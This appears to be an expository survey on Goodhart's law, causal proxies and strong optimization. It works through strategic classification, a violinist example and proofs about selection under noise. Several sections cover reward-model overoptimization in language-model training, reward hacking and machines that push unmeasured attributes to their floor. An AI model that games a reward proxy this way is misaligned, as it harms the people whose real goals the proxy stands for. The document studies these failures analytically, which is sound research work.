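# Extremal Goodhart failures of causally valid proxies under strong optimization

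## Background: proxies, optimizers and the causal test for gaming

Goodhart's law says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it used to track once people use it to guide decisions. The economist Charles Goodhart described this in 1975 in relation to British monetary policy, and later writers have applied it to exams, credit scores and the training of AI systems. Much of the practical advice based on the law is to choose a better measure. A popular version is to reward the causes of the desired outcome, on the grounds that nobody can fake those without also producing the outcome.

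Amazon had a small case of Goodhart's law in 2026. The company tracks how heavily its software engineers use AI tools, partly by counting tokens, the chunks of text (about three quarters of a word each) that a language model reads and writes. The count was useful as a rough gauge because the long-run results of engineering work arrive late and are hard to isolate. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) cites a company memo saying that token use and similar measures have correlated well with the outputs that matter. Then an unofficial leaderboard, Kirorank, began ranking staff by their activity on Amazon's AI coding platform. Some employees set AI agents running on meaningless tasks to climb it, and Amazon took it down. The memo calls the metrics "deeply flawed", but Amazon still uses them. As a safeguard, managers are supposed to look at the 90th percentile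 of AI users on their teams and check whether output has risen along with usage, according to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026). *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (ABC News, 2026) describes executives at other firms who promoted heavy token use in the spring as a sign of high-performing staff, and companies that by July faced rising costs without a matching rise in productivity.

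In this example, the target is useful engineering work, the outcome the designer wants. The proxy is the token count, the measurable quantity that someone optimizes in place of the target. (Papers write the target as G, Y, V or R and the proxy as M, U or S.) Optimization strength is how far an optimizer moves the proxy from its ordinary values. An engineer who uses AI when it helps applies very little optimization, while one who leaves agents running to raise their ranking applies a lot. The token count was informative about useful work under weak optimization, but much less so under strong optimization.

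Token use is related to output. An engineer who has a model write a needed program uses tokens and gets a program, while an agent looping on a pointless task uses tokens and produces nothing. The token count can rise by the same amount in both cases, and distinguishing them requires a model of what causes what, because past correlations are not enough.

### Causal models and interventions

The usual tool is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl did most to develop. Every variable in it has its own equation,

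X_i = g_i(PA_i, U_i),

where PA_i stands for the variable's "parents", its direct causes within the model, and U_i for everything the model leaves out. An arrow from each parent to its child turns the equations into a causal graph.

An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. It can change variables downstream in the causal graph, but not those upstream.

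A school admissions example shows the difference between observing a value and setting it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) cites the finding that children's success at school correlates strongly with the number of books in their parents' home. Suppose that a family's love of reading leads it to own more books and also helps the child at school. Without interference, more books predict better grades. If the admissions office then starts counting books and parents buy many that no one reads, the purchase overrides the equation that made the number of books depend on love of reading. Grades don't change, because the number of books does not appear in their equation.

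Hardt and colleagues modeled this as a game. One player publishes a classifier (a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features), and the other, knowing the rule, alters those features at a cost. The work founded a line of research known as strategic classification. The model makes a large simplification by measuring the classifier's accuracy against people's original features. It therefore leaves out the possibility that people really improve when they change, and treats all adaptation as gaming. That suits the case of unread books, but it is an odd way to treat a student who responds to an exam by studying.

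### Improvement as a causal effect

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) removed the simplification in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* by combining a model of how people respond to a rule with a causal model of the effects of their responses.

The first part is standard economics. A person with features x faces a scoring rule f and picks the action a that maximizes

f(x + a) − c(a; x),

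the score after the change minus the cost of making it. Write Δ(x; f) for the features she ends up with. The second part treats her change as an intervention on whichever features she altered, while holding fixed what her original features reveal about her. So the question is a counterfactual one: what would the target have been for this same person, had her features been Δ(x; f) instead of x? Averaging over the population gives the improvement that the rule incentivizes,

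I(f) = E[Y after adaptation] − E[Y].

If I(f) is positive, the rule incentivizes improvement. Otherwise, Miller and colleagues say it incentivizes gaming. They informally describe gaming in its everyday sense, as a response that changes the score but not the target. Their formal definition also includes rules with a negative I(f), where people's adaptation makes the target worse. Because I(f) is an average, a rule can pass the test while some people end up worse off. A companion definition, I(f; x), measures the effect for people who start with features x.

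The running example is a software company that filters job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, whose code is freely available to the public. Applicants find out and contribute more. Whether this improves their programming skill depends on why skill and contributions are correlated. In the first case, skill leads to contributions because good programmers are more inclined to join such projects, so an applicant who pads her record doesn't become a better programmer. In the second, contributions lead to skill because people learn by writing code that others review. Suppose that each extra contribution in the second case adds half a point of skill, and that the filter induces everyone to make three more. Then I(f) is 1.5 in the second case and zero in the first. The company's historical data could show the same correlation in both.

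In the first world, contributions are a downstream proxy, meaning that the target influences them. In the second, they are an upstream proxy, meaning that they are built from causes of the target. Unlike books in an attic, both kinds have a causal link to skill. From here on, a causally valid proxy is one with a causal path to or from the target that holds over the tested range. Either kind can qualify, but changes to the proxy affect the target only if the proxy is upstream.

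### The rule of thumb and its support

People conclude from this that incentives should reward causal features and avoid merely correlated ones. The core of the argument, from Miller and colleagues, is that only a change to a causal variable can change the target. They also prove that designing good incentives is at least as hard as working out what causes what. Suppose a procedure finds an improvement-inducing rule whenever one exists. Take two variables with a known link of unknown direction, call one of them the target, and make the other easy to change and every other change prohibitively difficult. The procedure will find a rule if the other variable causes the target, and report failure if the target causes the other variable. Repeating this for every link recovers the direction of every arrow in the causal graph, provided that each cause has some setting that raises its effect on average.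 Observational data alone generally cannot determine these directions.

Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2021), in *Gaming Helps!*, make the same distinction feature by feature. In their model, the target is a weighted sum of a person's features plus noise. Changing a feature with a non-zero weight, which they call "meaningful", counts as improvement, while changing a feature with zero weight to raise one's score counts as gaming. In their example, a university could predict success from school grades or from the make of car in which applicants' parents arrive on visit day. Applicants study if the university puts weight on grades, but rent a nicer car if it puts weight on cars. Cars then predict success less well, and the university drops them when it refits its formula to the new data. Bechavod and colleagues show that this periodic refitting can recover the true weights, so a designer need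 not know in advance which features are causal. The result depends on people really changing their features (studying for the exam, not cheating on it) and on the model being linear.

The newest and strongest formal support comes from *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026), which considers a bank that predicts loan repayment. Income affects repayment directly, while education predicts it only because both depend on something the bank cannot see, such as social background. For some incomes, this hidden factor decides whether a borrower repays. A bank that looks only at income can set its cutoff above this range, and applicants with enough at stake will raise their incomes past the cutoff and become people who do repay. Under the theorem's conditions, such a rule makes no errors once people have adapted, for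 every adaptation budget above some finite threshold. A bank that also rewards education encourages applicants to spend effort on something that does not help them repay. In simulations, the best rule put less weight on the spurious feature as budgets grew and eventually ignored it. When applicants had larger budgets than the bank had planned for, only the rule that excluded the spurious feature stayed accurate.

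One condition of this result is that more of a causal feature never makes the outcome worse. Where that condition doesn't hold, causal features can fail too, so the result doesn't guarantee that they withstand arbitrarily strong optimization.

Two other qualifications are unrelated to extremes. First, *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) raises the practical objection that sorting features with a causal graph requires domain knowledge that designers often lack. Second, Miller and colleagues themselves show that a rule can rely entirely on a non-causal feature and still produce improvement. Suppose X causes Y, Y causes Z, and the rule scores only Z. If raising X and Z together takes less effort than raising Z alone, people will raise both, and Y will rise with X. In hiring, X might be hours of practice, Y skill and Z a portfolio. If practice makes a portfolio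 easier to build, scoring portfolios gets people to practise. In their example, I(f) equals −C₁₂, where C₁₂ is the term in the cost function that describes how changing one feature affects the cost of changing the other. If C₁₂ is negative, each change makes the other easier, and the target rises. If it is zero, the target stays the same. If it is positive, people cut back on X to save effort for Z, and the target falls. Whether a rule produces improvement therefore depends on these costs as well as on the causal graph.

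### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

Strategic classification deals with people who react to a rule. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, take a wider view and sort the failures by mechanism. In their basic set-up each state s of the world has a goal value G(s) and a proxy value M(s), and a regulator who can see only M keeps the states where M(s) is at least some threshold c. Raising c is a simple way of raising optimization strength. They distinguish four variants:

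- In regressional Goodhart, selecting on a noisy proxy also selects for its noise, so the target falls short of what the proxy predicts.
- In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the proxy into a range where its old relation to the target no longer holds.
- In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own intervention breaks the relation between proxy and target, as when a teacher raises a grade by rewriting it.
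- In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals acts on the metric in a way that spoils it for the regulator.

Kirorank belongs mainly under the last heading. The rule of thumb applies most directly to the causal and adversarial variants, since both depend on what happens when somebody acts on the proxy. Selection alone is enough to produce regressional and extremal failures, and Manheim and Garrabrant note that these arise whatever the causal structure. A single case can also involve several variants.

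### A language model as the agent

A language model in training can take the place of the job applicant, with no intention to game anything. Its "features" are the properties of its text, and the score usually comes from a reward model.

Developers build a reward model from comparisons in which people, or sometimes another AI model, mark the better of two answers to the same prompt. The developers then train a network to give each answer a score r so that the differences between scores predict these judgements. In the most common version, the predicted probability that answer A beats answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Since the judgements respond to an answer's quality with some error, the score is a downstream proxy for quality, although some of the textual properties that raise it may well make an answer good.

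Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more probable. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, which they call the reference. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the objective that most such methods share: maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref),

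where x is now the prompt, y the answer, π the optimized model and π_ref the reference. The last term is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler),

D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_{y∼π}[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ].

The KL divergence is the average log ratio between the optimized and the original probabilities, taken over answers from the optimized model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the two models are identical, and log 2, about 0.69 nats, if the optimized model drops answers that held half of the original probability and doubles the probability of the rest. As in the job applicant's problem, the objective is a score minus a penalty, which here is the KL term. The exact solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the total to one, so a smaller β means stronger optimization.

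Best-of-n reaches a similar end with no further training of the language model. It draws n answers from the reference model, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. This is selection in the plainest sense, close to the regulator's threshold, and n serves as the dial for optimization strength. The resulting KL divergence has a well-known formula,

log n − (n − 1)/n,

and a short derivation. Rank all possible answers by score and let u, between 0 and 1, be the share of the reference model's output that an answer beats. Under the reference model u is uniform. The best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1), which is therefore also the ratio of new to old probability. The average of its logarithm is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, and the average of log u for the best of n draws is −1/n.

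At n = 4 the formula gives 0.64 nats, at n = 64 about 3.2, and at n = 1,000 about 5.9. For large n, each doubling adds only about 0.69 nats. No answer can become more than n times as likely as it was before.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula, which papers had for years used as an exact value, is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The true divergence never exceeds log 2, however large n gets, while the formula grows without limit. The derivation above assumes that no two draws coincide, and the formula is accurate when repeats are rare, meaning that n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below one. Long free-form answers usually meet that condition at moderate n, but for yes-or-no questions the formula can badly overstate the divergence.

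## Conceptual analysis: how a proxy that causes the target can still fail

Changing a downstream proxy does not change the target. *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017), the blog post that first set out the four variants of Goodhart's law, gives the example of someone who wants to be taller, notices that good basketball players are tall, and takes up basketball. The post recommends checking that a proxy causes the target before intervening on the proxy.

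An upstream proxy passes that check, but passing it does not settle whether a change to the proxy makes the target better or worse.

### What an arrow in a causal graph means

An arrow from X to Y in a causal graph means that X appears in the equation for Y, but that equation can have any shape. More water helps crops grow in a dry year and can drown them in a wet one, but the graph has the same arrow from water to harvest in both years.

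Epidemiologists sometimes add signs to the arrows in causal diagrams. According to *Causal Diagrams*, a guide to the method, an arrow from X to Y can have a plus sign only if raising X always raises the distribution of Y or leaves it unchanged, whatever values Y's other causes take. A minus sign requires that raising X always lowers the distribution or leaves it unchanged. If neither condition holds, as with the arrow from water to harvest, the arrow has no sign, and neither does any path that runs through it.

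The advice to reward causes only requires an arrow, whereas the theorem of Góis and colleagues also assumes something close to a plus sign.

### A straight line on a curve

Suppose that a violinist practises X hours a day, and that the quality of her playing at the end of the year is

Y = 6X − 0.5X².

She now practises two hours a day, which gives Y = 10. Her academy wants to reward something it can see before the year is over, and it has records of students who practise between one and three hours. A straight line fits those records well. The slope of the curve is 6 − X, which is 4 at the violinist's starting point, and the line that touches the curve there is

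M = 4X + 2.

Between one and three hours, M stays within 0.5 of Y. If practice times vary evenly over that range, the correlation between M and Y is about 0.998. An experiment would also support the line, since moving students from two hours to three raises Y by 3.5, close to the predicted 4. M is therefore a causally valid and rather good upstream proxy.

The academy then hands out rewards according to M. Adding a hours of practice costs the violinist c·a²/2, so she picks the a that maximizes

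4(2 + a) + 2 − c·a²/2.

She stops practicing when the reward for a little more practice, 4 per hour, equals the penalty for it, c·a per hour, so a = 4/c. A lower c means stronger optimization, much as a lower β does with a KL penalty.

| Cost c | Added hours a | Practice X | Proxy M | Target Y | Change in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 26 | 18 | +8 |
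| 0.5 | 8 | 10 | 42 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 12 | 50 | 0 | −10 |

At c = 1 the reward happens to take the violinist to the top of the curve. At c = 0.5 she practises ten hours a day and plays no better than she did at two hours. At c = 0.4 she plays as badly as someone who never practises, though her score is five times what it was. The feature, the causal graph and the scoring rule are the same in every row.

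Adding a hours changes the proxy by 4a and the target by 4a − 0.5a², so the gap between them is 0.5a². This gap hardly matters when a is small, but it cancels the whole benefit at a = 8, and she adds more than 8 hours whenever the cost is below 0.5.

The academy would have done less damage by rewarding a worse metric, such as the hours students record in a practice diary, which they can make up. At c = 0.4, the violinist would record twelve hours, practise for two, and play as well as before, so Y would stay at 10. Raising a proxy that has no effect on the target can lower the target only by taking effort away from something useful. Raising a causal proxy can lower the target directly, as the extra hours of real practice do for the violinist.

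### Simplified relations and changes of regime

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two cases. They call one of them model insufficiency. Here the relation between proxy and target is the same everywhere, but the designer works with a simplified version that is accurate only near the data. Their example is a low-degree polynomial, which fits because the higher-order terms are small in the observed region, and which fails when selection moves to a region where those terms are large. The academy made this mistake. Written around the starting point, the violinist's curve is

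Y = 10 + 4(X − 2) − 0.5(X − 2)²,

and M is the same expression without the last term. That term is at most 0.5 in the academy's records and 50 at twelve hours of practice. Designers may simplify because they have few observations or because they prefer a simple measure. More commonly, in Manheim and Garrabrant's view, they have only seen the system while nobody was optimizing it.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a similar example, the human taste for sugar. Sugar was correlated with nutrition and survival when it was scarce, but people who can get as much as they like eat enough to become less healthy.

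The other case is a change of regime, where the relation itself changes beyond some boundary. In the simplest version, the target equals M + x for M up to a threshold and M + y above it. For instance, the relation between wind speed and height changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. However many measurements someone takes near the ground, the relation they learn can be correct there and still be wrong higher up.

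Height is upstream of wind speed, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant's other wind example involves a downstream proxy, a gauge that reads too low when the wind exceeds its design tolerance. The wind still causes damage in the same way, but a reading near the top of the scale can accompany far more damage than the usual relation would predict. Downstream proxies can therefore also have extremal failures, even without tampering.

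Garrabrant's best-known example is basketball. Height directly helps a player, so it is an upstream proxy for ability. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 m). A pituitary disorder caused his height, and he needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet.

Wadlow's case differs from the violinist's because height might still have been an advantage to him, other things being equal, but the disorder that made him tall also made him weak. A scout who picks by height usually gets players who are tall for ordinary reasons, but at the far end of the range the scout gets someone who is tall for a different reason, which has effects of its own. This can happen without anyone intervening on height. A scout who asked beforehand whether height causes ability would correctly conclude that it does, and would still end up with a player who can hardly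 walk. Garrabrant points out that past data give little warning, because so few natural cases lie at the extreme that all of them could be bad without much effect on the overall correlation.

### Trade-offs with what the proxy omits

A limit on what is possible can also make a proxy fail, even when the curve doesn't bend and no unusual cause appears. *Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates this with two correlated, normally distributed variables and a rule that only points within some distance of the center can exist. Suppose the correlation is 0.8, both variables have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the limit is a circle of radius 5. Someone draws many points and keeps the one with the highest proxy value. At first, the target rises by about 0.8 units for each extra unit of proxy. Without the circle, this trend would continue and the failure would not occur. But the trend meets the circle at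 a proxy value of about 3.9, where the target is about 3.1. At a proxy value of 4.9, the target can be at most 1. At the highest possible proxy value, 5, the target is 0, which is its average. Random draws would take trillions of attempts to get close to that point, but an optimizer that can move along the edge of the circle needs far fewer.

Limited resources create such edges. *Constructing Goodhart*, another blog post, retells an old story about Soviet nail factories that had targets for the number of nails and made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The number, size and strength of the nails all contribute to economic value, and a factory can make more nails without harm until it starts giving up size and strength to do so.

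*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turned this into a general model. The state of the world, s, consists of L attributes. A person's utility U, the target, depends on all of them, while the proxy depends on only some. Utility strictly increases in every attribute, so each has a positive causal effect on the target. The constraint C(s) ≤ 0 represents finite resources, where C also strictly increases in every attribute, and each attribute has a lowest possible value. A machine gradually changes the state, raising the proxy towards its maximum.

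Their first theorem shows that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If some omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly without reducing the proxy and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy counts. This would raise the proxy, so the process could not yet have converged.

That need not be a disaster, since the omitted attributes might matter little. The second theorem describes when it is one. Pick any level of utility u, however low. For any proxy that omits something, utility eventually falls to u or below, on two conditions:

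- The set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact for every u. In this setting, that means closed and bounded. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The first condition is also necessary for a guarantee that covers every such proxy. Diminishing returns are one way to satisfy it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version, the utility gained per unit of resources used to raise an attribute never increases as the attribute grows, and tends to zero. They also require that utility and resource use each be a sum of separate terms for each attribute, and that the resources needed per unit of increase in an attribute stay above a positive minimum.

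Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but their proxy includes only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can sum to at most 100. Suppose that revenue and engagement quality start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total utility of 16. Shifting resources evenly towards the proxy raises the total to 20, when all four are at 5, and then lowers it. If attributes cannot go below zero, the proxy reaches its maximum with revenue and engagement quality at about 7.07 and diversity and well-being at zero, for a total of about 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, using any pair of attributes as the proxy eventually reduced total utility below its starting level.

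The violinist's curve can come from the same source. Let Z be her physical condition, and let

Y = 6X + Z.

Each extra hour of practice now helps by the same amount, and better condition helps too. But practice wears her out, so her condition, Z, can be at most −0.5X². If she stays as fit as her hours allow, Y is again 6X − 0.5X². A trade-off with an unmeasured variable can therefore produce a curve that bends when plotted against practice alone.

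The harm from maximizing the proxy depends on how far Z can fall. If practising takes no effort, only her condition, Z, limits how long she practises. If a doctor steps in when Z reaches −18, she can't practise for more than six hours, and maximizing the proxy gives the best possible result. With a floor of −50, she practises for ten hours and Y = 10, and with a floor of −72, she practises for twelve hours and Y = 0.

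Neth criticizes the theorem for that dependence in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming philosophy paper. Compactness alone does not imply that anything gets worse, because the floors may prevent it. Neth's example has two features, x and y, the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and a target of x + y. Maximizing x pushes y to its floor of zero and leaves the target at about 4.25. That is a loss from a starting point of x = y = 3, where the target is 6, but a small gain from x = y = 2, where it is 4. Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a worst possible value, even though proxies can fail when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

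Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance instead. It holds when some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Together with the first theorem, this implies that fully optimizing the proxy leaves the target lower than it started. The condition correctly holds in the violinist's case when the floor is −72 and fails when the floor is −18. A designer can also try to check it without a formula for the target, by asking whether losing all of something the metric ignores would be worse than the present situation. Like the original theorems, though, it only covers the end of the process and doesn't estimate how soon problems begin.

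Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine remedies. If the machine can hold every omitted attribute fixed, a suitable proxy equals the true utility on all the states the machine can reach, which removes the problem. Alternatively, the person can keep replacing the proxy with one based on the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources. Similarly, an academy that redrew its line each time the violinist added a little practice would see the slope fall to zero at six hours and would stop rewarding extra practice there. Repeatedly replacing the proxy guarantees improvement for a while, provided the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person updates the proxy. If the machine may waste resources, the best worst-case policy is to switch it off immediately.

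Neth objects that people use proxies because some things are hard to measure, and these remedies require measuring those same things. A weaker policy is to stop optimizing as soon as the target starts to fall, which requires knowing only the direction of change. Even that can be hard to determine if the damage shows up late or has several possible causes.

### Is the fault only in the causal model?

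A defender of causal metrics can reply that the fault lies in the academy's causal model, which treated a curve as a line, and not in causal reasoning itself. Mateusz generalizes this reply in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, a blog post from the research group Convergence Analysis. A designer who knew everything relevant about how interventions affect the target, and how the target affects measurements, could in principle work out the best intervention. Mateusz therefore argues that every Goodhart problem comes from a mistake about causal relations or from a lack of computing power. The mistake can be about structure (which variables affect which), function (the shape of the effect) or randomness (the distribution of everything left out). On this view, extremal Goodhart is a special case of a functional error.

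The formal definition of improvement also seems to help the defender. By the test of Miller and colleagues, the academy's rule has I(f) = 8 at c = 1, zero at c = 0.5 and −10 at c = 0.4, so it counts as gaming in the last two cases. Because the definition compares actual outcomes for the target, it stays accurate when the curve bends.

This is all correct, but the rule of thumb still fails. It was attractive because it seemed to need only a list of causes, which Mateusz would call knowledge of structure, and the academy had that right. To apply the formal definition at c = 0.4, the academy would also have needed to know Y at twelve hours. Changing only the cost of effort can also change the classification, so being a cause does not by itself make a feature impossible to game. The everyday meaning of gaming fits even less well, because the violinist did what the academy hoped she would do,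 only more of it.

According to a footnote in Mateusz's post, for optimizing the intervention to also optimize the target, the function between them needs to be monotonic only on the set of interventions the agent will choose from. For the violinist, this set depends on c, so the academy has to know how strong the optimization will be before it can tell whether its causal knowledge is sufficient.

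Existing records are not, in general, enough to learn how a proxy affects its target outside the observed range. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues, 2020) proves this for interventions that push a feature outside that range, assuming only that the causal function is continuous. For any prediction rule and any amount of error, there is a causal model that fits the existing data perfectly but in which the rule's worst-case squared error exceeds the best achievable by at least that amount. This is true even when the data fully determine the causal function within the observed range.

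A second student could have a curve that is identical to the violinist's up to three hours and then continues as a straight line with slope 3. At twelve hours, her Y would be 40.5, while the violinist's would be 0. Researchers could not distinguish the two students using records or experiments from the range between one and three hours, however large and well designed the experiments were.

Assumptions about the shape of the curve can fill the gap. If the academy knew that the curve was quadratic, exact values at one, two and three hours would determine all of it. Noisy data make this much harder, because the curved term is 100 times as large at twelve hours as at three. An error of 0.1 in its coefficient moves the prediction for twelve hours by 10, which is the violinist's entire original Y. Christiansen and colleagues also offer a practical method that assumes the function continues in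 a straight line beyond the data. This would work for the second student but fail badly for the first.

A weaker assumption is a limit K on how steep the function can be. If the intervention also breaks any link between the feature and hidden causes, the extra worst-case squared error is at most 4δ²K², where δ is the greatest distance from the observed range. The bound holds because two functions that agree at the edge of the data can drift apart by at most 2K per unit of distance. The violinist's slope stays between 6 and −6 over the first twelve hours, so K = 6. The bound is useful a tenth of an hour beyond the data, where it allows an error of 1.2 in Y, but not at twelve hours, where it allows an error of 108.

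Kleiber's law, which Mateusz lists among the functional errors, shows how a narrow range of data can hide the difference between two formulas. Biologists expected animals' basal metabolic rate to grow with the 2/3 power of body mass, but Max Kleiber's observations in the 1930s pointed to the 3/4 power. For two animals whose masses differ by a factor of two, the two formulas predict ratios of metabolic rates that differ by only 6%. For a millionfold difference in mass, the predicted ratios differ by a factor of more than three.

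So the defender is right that more causal knowledge would prevent the failure. The academy could get it from medicine, or from a trial in which some students practise for twelve hours. But it would have to look for evidence about the amounts of practice the optimizer will reach, and checking that practice improves playing gives it no reason to do that.

### Disputes over the categories

If extremal failures are errors in a causal model, the line between the extremal and causal variants may seem arbitrary. Manheim and Garrabrant draw it between selecting and intervening, so a designer who only selects on the basis of a wrong causal model can get regressional or extremal failures but not causal ones. Manheim's *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* repeats the point. In one case from the joint paper, the target depends on the metric and on another cause that the designer ignored. The result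 is regressional if the ignored cause behaves like ordinary noise, and a change of regime if its effect is nonlinear. The violinist is harder to classify this way, since she intervenes on her own practice and the causal link the academy assumes is real. "Extremal" still describes her case best, because the error is in the extrapolation.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* criticizes the scheme on three grounds. First, the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful. Second, some categories are defined statistically and another refers to agents, so it is hard to show that the categories don't overlap and that they cover every case, though the critic now largely accepts this problem. Third, regressional Goodhart isn't Goodhart's law at all. If seven-foot players are on average better than shorter ones, then height is as good a measure among the very tall as it was before, and the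 tallest player isn't the best simply because height is an imperfect measure. In reply, Manheim agreed that the adversarial category needed more work and added that failures involving several agents are single-agent failures caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

The complaint about regressional Goodhart is partly right, and it makes the extremal category look more important. When selection for noise is the only problem, Garrabrant still advises choosing the option with the highest proxy value, because it is still the best bet. But the academy would choose badly if it followed that advice with a student who can reach twelve hours.

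More recent work tries to replace the list of categories with formal conditions. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2025) conclude that a model that learns from data without knowing the underlying causal structure ends up with a proxy that departs from the true goal. They distinguish three structures: ordinary confounding, where a hidden factor affects both variables; "mirror confounding", which they introduce; and a cascading structure adapted from earlier work. Each contains a goal, a proxy and the covariates the model learns from, and some also contain hidden variables. This work concerns designers who don't know the causal graph, so it complements the violinist's case, where the designer knows the graph but not the curve.

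A companion paper, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), classifies outcomes instead of causes. It writes the goal as the proxy plus a discrepancy, G = M + ξ, and examines how G behaves in cases where M exceeds a threshold m, as m rises towards the maximum of M. If M and G stay positively correlated and the average of G approaches its maximum, there is no Goodhart effect. If the correlation vanishes but G still approaches its maximum, the effect is benign. If G approaches its minimum, the effect is strong. The violinist's equation gives no Goodhart effect when practice is limited to six hours a day, because the highest scores go with the best playing, but a strong one when the limit is twelve, because the highest scores then go with the worst playing.

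## Theorems on selection: when noise in the proxy outweighs the target

The violinist's academy misjudged the shape of a causal effect. A proxy can also mislead when every effect is linear and the only complication is noise. The harm then depends on whether the noise enters the target or the proxy.

### Noise in the target and noise in the proxy

Suppose that the proxy causes the target, with

G = M + noise,

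and that the noise averages zero and is independent of M. Then, for every m,

E[G | M = m] = m.

Cases selected for the highest M have, on average, the target value that M predicts, because a high M carries no information about the noise. If every extra hour of practice improved a violinist's playing by the same amount, an academy could admit the students who practise most, and they would on average play as well as their hours predicted, however erratic the other influences on their playing. The academy might still miss a gifted student who rarely practises.

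Now suppose that the target causes the proxy:

M = G + ξ.

At an audition, M could be the judge's score, G the true quality of the playing and ξ the judge's error. A high score can come from good playing, a generous error or both, so an academy that admits the top scorers also selects for generous errors. Manheim and Garrabrant use this equation, with a normally distributed error, as their simple model of regressional Goodhart. They say that no inexact metric can avoid the effect. This claim is too strong if the effect means a shortfall from what the proxy predicts, because noise in the target makes the results of selection less certain but not worse on average.

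### The share of a gain that reaches the target

When G and ξ are independent and normal, the size of the shortfall follows from a short calculation. Measure both from their means. The probability density of quality g together with error m − g is proportional to

exp( −g²/(2·Var(G)) − (m − g)²/(2·Var(ξ)) ).

The most probable way to reach a score of m is the g that maximizes this expression. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives g/Var(G) = (m − g)/Var(ξ), and the mean of a normal distribution is also its most probable value, so

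E[G | M = m] = m · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(ξ)).

On average, a fixed share of any gain in the proxy is a gain in the target, and the rest is error. If true quality has a standard deviation of 2 points and the judge's error has a standard deviation of 1 point, that share is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. A player who scores 5 points above average is therefore expected to be 4 points better than average, and one who scores 10 points above is expected to be 8 points better.

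Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove this identity and an approximate version for a normal target with a small, bounded error. They note that if this were the only effect, the target would always rise with the proxy. In their experiments it eventually fell, so either the errors had a different distribution or another kind of failure occurred.

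The direction of the causal arrow matters less with normal distributions than with others. If the distributions are normal, the academy can multiply every score, measured from the average, by 0.8. The rescaled score then predicts quality correctly at every level, as an upstream proxy would, and the ranking of the players stays the same. In the upstream equation, E[G | M = m] is a straight line whatever the noise distribution, but in the downstream equation the error's share of the score can grow as scores rise, until the target accounts for almost none of it.

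### Light and heavy tails

What matters is the tail of the error, meaning how the probability P(ξ > x) shrinks as x grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every t > 0,

e^(tx) · P(ξ > x) → ∞ as x → ∞,

so that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential. Otherwise it is light-tailed. Normal, exponential and bounded distributions have light tails. Log-normal distributions, power laws and Student-t distributions, which look like a normal distribution in the middle but have power-law tails, are heavy-tailed.

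The chance that an error above 10 also exceeds 11 depends on the error's distribution. For a standard normal error, the chance is about 1 in 40,000, and the chance of exceeding the next point falls as the level rises. For an exponential error with scale 1, it is 37% at every level. For a power law with P(ξ > x) = 1/x³, it is 75% and rises with the level, so an error above 100 has a 97% chance of exceeding 101.

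### Strong selection when the error is independent

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is mainly about KL penalties, but two of its theorems cover plain selection, where an optimizer keeps only the cases with M ≥ t. The theorems give the limit of the average target value among those cases as t goes to infinity. Both assume that G and ξ are independent and that G has a finite mean.

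- Theorem 5 covers heavy-tailed errors. The error must be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition, which requires that the sum of two independent errors exceed x about twice as often as a single error does when x is large. The target's tail must also be lighter than the error's by a clear margin: for some p > 1, t^p · P(G > t)/P(ξ > t) must tend to zero. Then E[G | M ≥ t] returns to E[G], the average without any selection.
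- Theorem 6 covers light-tailed errors. If P(ξ > t + 1)/P(ξ > t) tends to zero and G has no upper limit, then E[G | M ≥ t] rises to infinity. It does not matter whether the target's tail is lighter or heavier than the error's.

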